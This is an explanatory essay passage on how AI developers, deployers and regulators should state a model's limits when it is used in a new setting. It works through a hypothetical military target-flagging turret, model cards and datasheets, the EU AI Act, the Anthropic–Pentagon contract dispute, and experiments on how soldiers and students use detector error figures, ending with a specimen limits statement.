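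The deployer, here the army unit, knows the place. Its officers can find out how many enemies come and whether herders carry rifles, and they will hear early if a militia changes sides. But they usually can't inspect the training data, and they may have their own reasons to play down a limit. British police chiefs, for instance, dropped a stricter threshold for face searches because it gave their forces fewer leads.

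A regulator has no product to sell or leads to lose. It can require every developer to report the same figures in the same form, so that buyers can compare products, and it can penalise omissions. But it hasn't seen the recordings or the valley, so it depends on what the other two tell it.

The formula for precision shows why the developer and the deployer need each other. Let h be the share of enemies the turret flags, f the share of harmless people it flags, and π the share of passers-by who are hostile. Then

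$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

The developer can measure the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f at the outpost, and the unit can estimate the base rate π for its own district. In the valley without herders, values of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 give a 16% chance that a person flagged as hostile is hostile, which neither party could have calculated alone. With the armed herders, f rises to 0.30, so the unit also has to measure f again. This suggests that the developer should state what it measured and on whom, the unit should add the local figures, and the regulator should make sure that both do so.

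### Model cards and datasheets

The best-known way for developers to state a model's limits is the model card, a short document published with the model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), partly so that buyers could compare models on more than a single score. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a card has nine sections, which cover the model, its intended use, its training and test data, how its makers measured its performance, what they found, and any ethical concerns or advice for users.

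Two of these sections matter most when someone moves a model to a new setting. "Factors" lists the groups of people, equipment and surroundings across which performance may vary, and the quantitative analyses should then give results for each. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that "Intended use" should also name out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones. For the turret, that would mean naming other stretches of the same frontier.

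A datasheet does the same for the data. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet of operating characteristics. In their version, a dataset's creators state why they collected the data, what the data contain, how they obtained and labelled them, and who maintains them. A datasheet for the outpost's recordings would show that half the people in them were hostile, which a buyer needs to know before trusting the turret's scores.

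### What the law requires

Both documents began as voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes much of their content compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control access to essential services. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to be used. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people.

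These duties depend on the intended purpose, which the provider defines. A provider whose data came from one hospital can comply more easily by naming that kind of hospital as the setting. The act then requires the deployer to follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, to make sure the data suit the purpose.

None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would never cover the turret.

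American medical device law also starts from intended use, the purpose the maker objectively intends, as shown by its labelling and advertising. The Food and Drug Administration judges a device for that use, and a maker generally needs a new review to market it for a substantially different one. But doctors may lawfully use a device outside its label if they think a patient needs it. The stated limit therefore restricts the seller much more than the user, whereas the AI Act will bind both.

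### What developers write

Left to themselves, developers mostly describe how they trained a model and say little about where it fails. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In October 2022, 32,111 of the models had a card. That is only 43%, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Many of the cards lacked the sections a new user needs most:

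| Section filled in | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Even a model card with a section on limitations may not help someone who wants to use the model in a new setting. Only 30.1% of those sections discussed limits of the data, or about 5% of all cards. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% warned against a misapplication. The evaluation results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide the model's failure on a particular group.

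Liang and colleagues found the sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed warnings under unusual headings. Many of the cards also belonged to hobby projects that would not be used in a hospital. The counts are now four years old, and developers may have improved since, but at the time the share of cards with a limitations section was falling while the share with a training section was rising.

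Effort doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to writing model cards. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card was about 600 words long and took about 40 minutes to write. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% over the following three weeks. The first batch, of 26 models, coincided with Thanksgiving and showed no clear effect. This gives developers a weak commercial reason to write cards, but download counts don't measure whether users heeded them, and some of the extra downloads could have gone to people with an unsuitable use in mind.

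The 40-minute figure also applies only if the developer already has the facts to report. A developer who has never tested a model at dusk can write "not tested at dusk" in a few seconds, but needs to run a trial to write anything more useful.

### A limit the customer refused

A developer can also make a limit a condition of sale, as Anthropic did with its Claude models. In 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept the condition. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic rejected that term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude a significant supply-chain risk,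 and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate individual rights, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't be able to restrict military operations. It also said it couldn't let a company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reported.

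Two courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If so, other suppliers may hesitate to put limits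 in their contracts.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely select targets. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons rests at least partly on a claim about Claude's reliability, which testers could check and a better model could make obsolete. Its ban on surveillance is about how people should use a model that works. A developer has special knowledge only about reliability, though any company may have moral reasons not to sell.

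The Pentagon's argument is stronger against a veto than against a warning. An army can read the warning "not tested for selecting targets without a person", decide to go ahead, and answer to the public for the result. But if the customer can override any limit, people near the weapon depend on the customer's own testing for their safety, and the Pentagon plans to cut its testing office's budget.

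### What soldiers did with a biased detector

In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, working with Canada's defence research agency, tested whether warnings of this kind change what people do. In a room surrounded by screens, 28 soldiers had to find simulated people and identify each as friend or foe, by day and by night. In some trials, a simulated detector highlighted some of the people. One version detected enemies more readily than friends, another did the reverse, and a third had no bias.

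The detector helped soldiers find people, especially at night. It also shifted their judgement of who was an enemy towards its own bias, but by less than it would have shifted an ideal observer's. Psychologists commonly find that people adjust too little, and call this "sluggish beta".

Following the bias can be reasonable. Suppose a detector draws a box around 90% of friends but only 50% of enemies, and the two are equally common. A person in a box then has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, chance of being a friend, while a person without one has only a 17% chance. A soldier who doesn't know about the bias can't use this. Justin Hollands told Motherboard that participants who were told about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it, but he didn't say how much more often they were right.

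In a related experiment, telling people about an aid's errors made them follow it less. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people at a Canadian university to look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An imperfect aid marked suspicious shapes. The researchers gave it two settings that made the same number of mistakes:

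| | Cautious setting | Eager setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines missed | 22% | 10% |
| False alarms on images without a mine | 12% | 24% |
| Images judged correctly | 83% | 83% |

People who knew nothing about the aid's settings reported mines more readily when it was set to raise alarms more readily, although mines were no more common. Those who had been told about the false alarms kept a steadier standard and trusted the aid more. The results of the two experiments are consistent, because the Canadian soldiers' detector gave a clue about who was a friend, while the more sensitive setting gave no reason to expect more mines. In both experiments, informed people came closer to using the aid as its errors warranted.

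But the information didn't help them find mines. Both groups averaged 81% to 82% correct with the aid, compared with 84% in their second session without it. The participants were novices, and trained sonar operators might make better use of the same facts.

The script for the eager setting also misstated the false alarm rate. It told participants to expect a false alarm on 24% of the trials, but the true figure was 24% of the images without a mine, which is 12% of all trials. If researchers who study how to describe error rates can use the wrong denominator, the turret's makers could easily do so too.

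### Which figure to give

People use some accuracy figures better than others. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had about 60 students steer a simulated swarm of drones while checking its photographs for threats, meaning people. An imperfect aid said "Danger" when it detected one. One group of students learned the aid's overall accuracy. Another learned its predictive values, meaning how often an alert was right and how often silence was right. The third learned its hit rate and correct rejection rate, which are the shares of threats and of harmless scenes that it judged correctly. This group relied on the aid less appropriately and scored lower than the other two.

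Du and colleagues blame the extra step people must take to get from a hit rate to the chance that an alert is genuine (the precision), which is to find the base rate and apply Bayes' rule in their heads. A developer can most easily measure the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, but the soldier needs the precision, so somebody should calculate it before the figures reach him.

Earlier work supports telling users an aid's precision directly. In a 2009 experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, which Du and colleagues describe, an aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but its answer "unknown" could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend. Telling participants how likely an alert was to be right improved their trust and reliance. Vague descriptions may help less. Another team told people that an aid's reliability was "slightly under 100%" and found no evidence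 of a benefit.

### Cadets and the words "extensive testing"

Some statements contain no figures. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, then usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. Some descriptions of the adviser said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" under these conditions, and others said it was still being tested.

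Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well-tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often under either description (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as these, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. That difference suggests that people with military training do heed a statement about testing. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and a false statement about testing can influence careful users too.

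The experiment also measured over-reliance. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45%, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is doubtful because the paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it reports 516 such trials for the cadets. That is nearly as many as the 524 or so easier trials with AI advice of any kind that the design would produce (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9). The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people kept a right answer because the advice agreed with it.

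Distrusting a system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-rely more on an aid that is always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. A soldier who served at the outpost, where 19 in 20 of the turret's alarms were right, would be badly prepared for the valley, where five in six are wrong.

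### Why "95% accurate" fails

The figure "95% accurate" gives no warning about the move to the valley without herders, where it is still true, and an officer may mistake it for precision. It also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Knocton's aid was 83% accurate on both settings, but the cautious setting missed more than twice as many mines.

The students in Du's experiment did well with an overall accuracy figure, but that figure described the same simulated task they were about to perform. An officer in the valley has a figure measured somewhere else. Adding "at the outpost" to it would at least prompt him to ask how the valley differs, but he would still need the error rates for each group and the local share of enemies to answer.

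### A specimen statement

Here is a possible statement for the turret in the valley without armed herders. The local trial and its numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Statement | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To show a soldier which approaching people to examine first. An alarm is not a reason to fire. | Developer and unit |
| Meaning of the labels | "Foe" means that a person looks like those whom soldiers at the outpost later identified as hostile. "Friend" means that a person looks like those they identified as harmless. Neither label takes account of surrender, wounds or a later change of alliances. | Developer |
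| Source of the data | Recordings of people who approached one frontier outpost during one summer. Half were hostile. Soldiers at the outpost supplied the labels, which may contain mistakes. | Developer |
| Conditions tested | Full daylight, 20 to 200 metres, original camera. The test used 10,000 people at the same outpost who were not in the training recordings. | Developer |
| Error rates by group | Missed 250 of 5,000 hostile people and flagged 250 of 5,000 harmless people. Flagged every harmless person with a visible rifle (250 of 250). Missed every enemy without one (250 of 250). | Developer |
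| Local trial | Flagged 15 of 300 harmless people in the valley. Too few enemies came to measure how many it misses here. | Unit |
| Results at the expected base rate | If 1 person in 100 is hostile, expect 590 alarms per 10,000 people: 95 for enemies and 495 for harmless people. Expect 5 enemies to pass without an alarm. | Unit, using the developer's rates |
| Conditions not tested | Dusk, night, rain, smoke, winter clothing, crowds, enemies in disguise, and places where more than 5% of harmless people carry rifles. | Developer and unit |
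| Signs that the turret has left its domain | The light sensor or rangefinder shows a value outside the tested range. More than 80 of the last 1,000 people set off the alarm. Patrols report armed civilians, new clothing or a change of alliances. | Unit |
| What to do then | Disconnect the gun, ignore the labels and have a soldier identify everyone. Tell the duty officer, who alone may put the turret back into use. | Unit |
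| Changes that require a new trial | Another site or season. A new camera, lens, model or alarm threshold. Any lasting change in who carries weapons or who counts as an enemy. | Developer and unit |

The row on error rates by group would do the most to protect the herders. The turret's error rate looks modest, at 5% for both hostile and harmless people, but splitting those groups by whether the person carries a rifle shows that the turret flags every armed civilian. An officer who knows that herders carry rifles could then predict the failure without a trial. However, the developer would have to think of splitting the groups that way, and with a real image classifier the misleading cue may be much harder to identify.

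Counting alarms is a simple check that needs no labels. About 59 people in every 1,000 should set off the turret in this valley, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 80. If the armed herders arrived, the count would pass 80 after about 90 more people. The unit couldn't tell from the count whether herders or enemies had caused the rise, which is why the remedy in the statement is a soldier instead of a new correction. The count would also be nearly useless against disguise, because alarms would fall only from 59 to about 50 per 1,000 if every enemy left his rifle behind.

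The expected results are uncertain because a trial with 15 false alarms among 300 harmless people is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% to 8%. Even if 1% of people are hostile and the turret still catches 95% of them, the share of flagged people who are hostile could range from one in ten to one in four. A careful unit would print that range beside the expected 590 people flagged.

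A soldier on watch won't reread eleven rows when the alarm sounds, so the unit could cover the full statement in training and attach a two-sentence label to the turret: "About five of every six people this turret flags here are harmless. If it flags more than 80 people in 1,000, disconnect it and call the duty officer."
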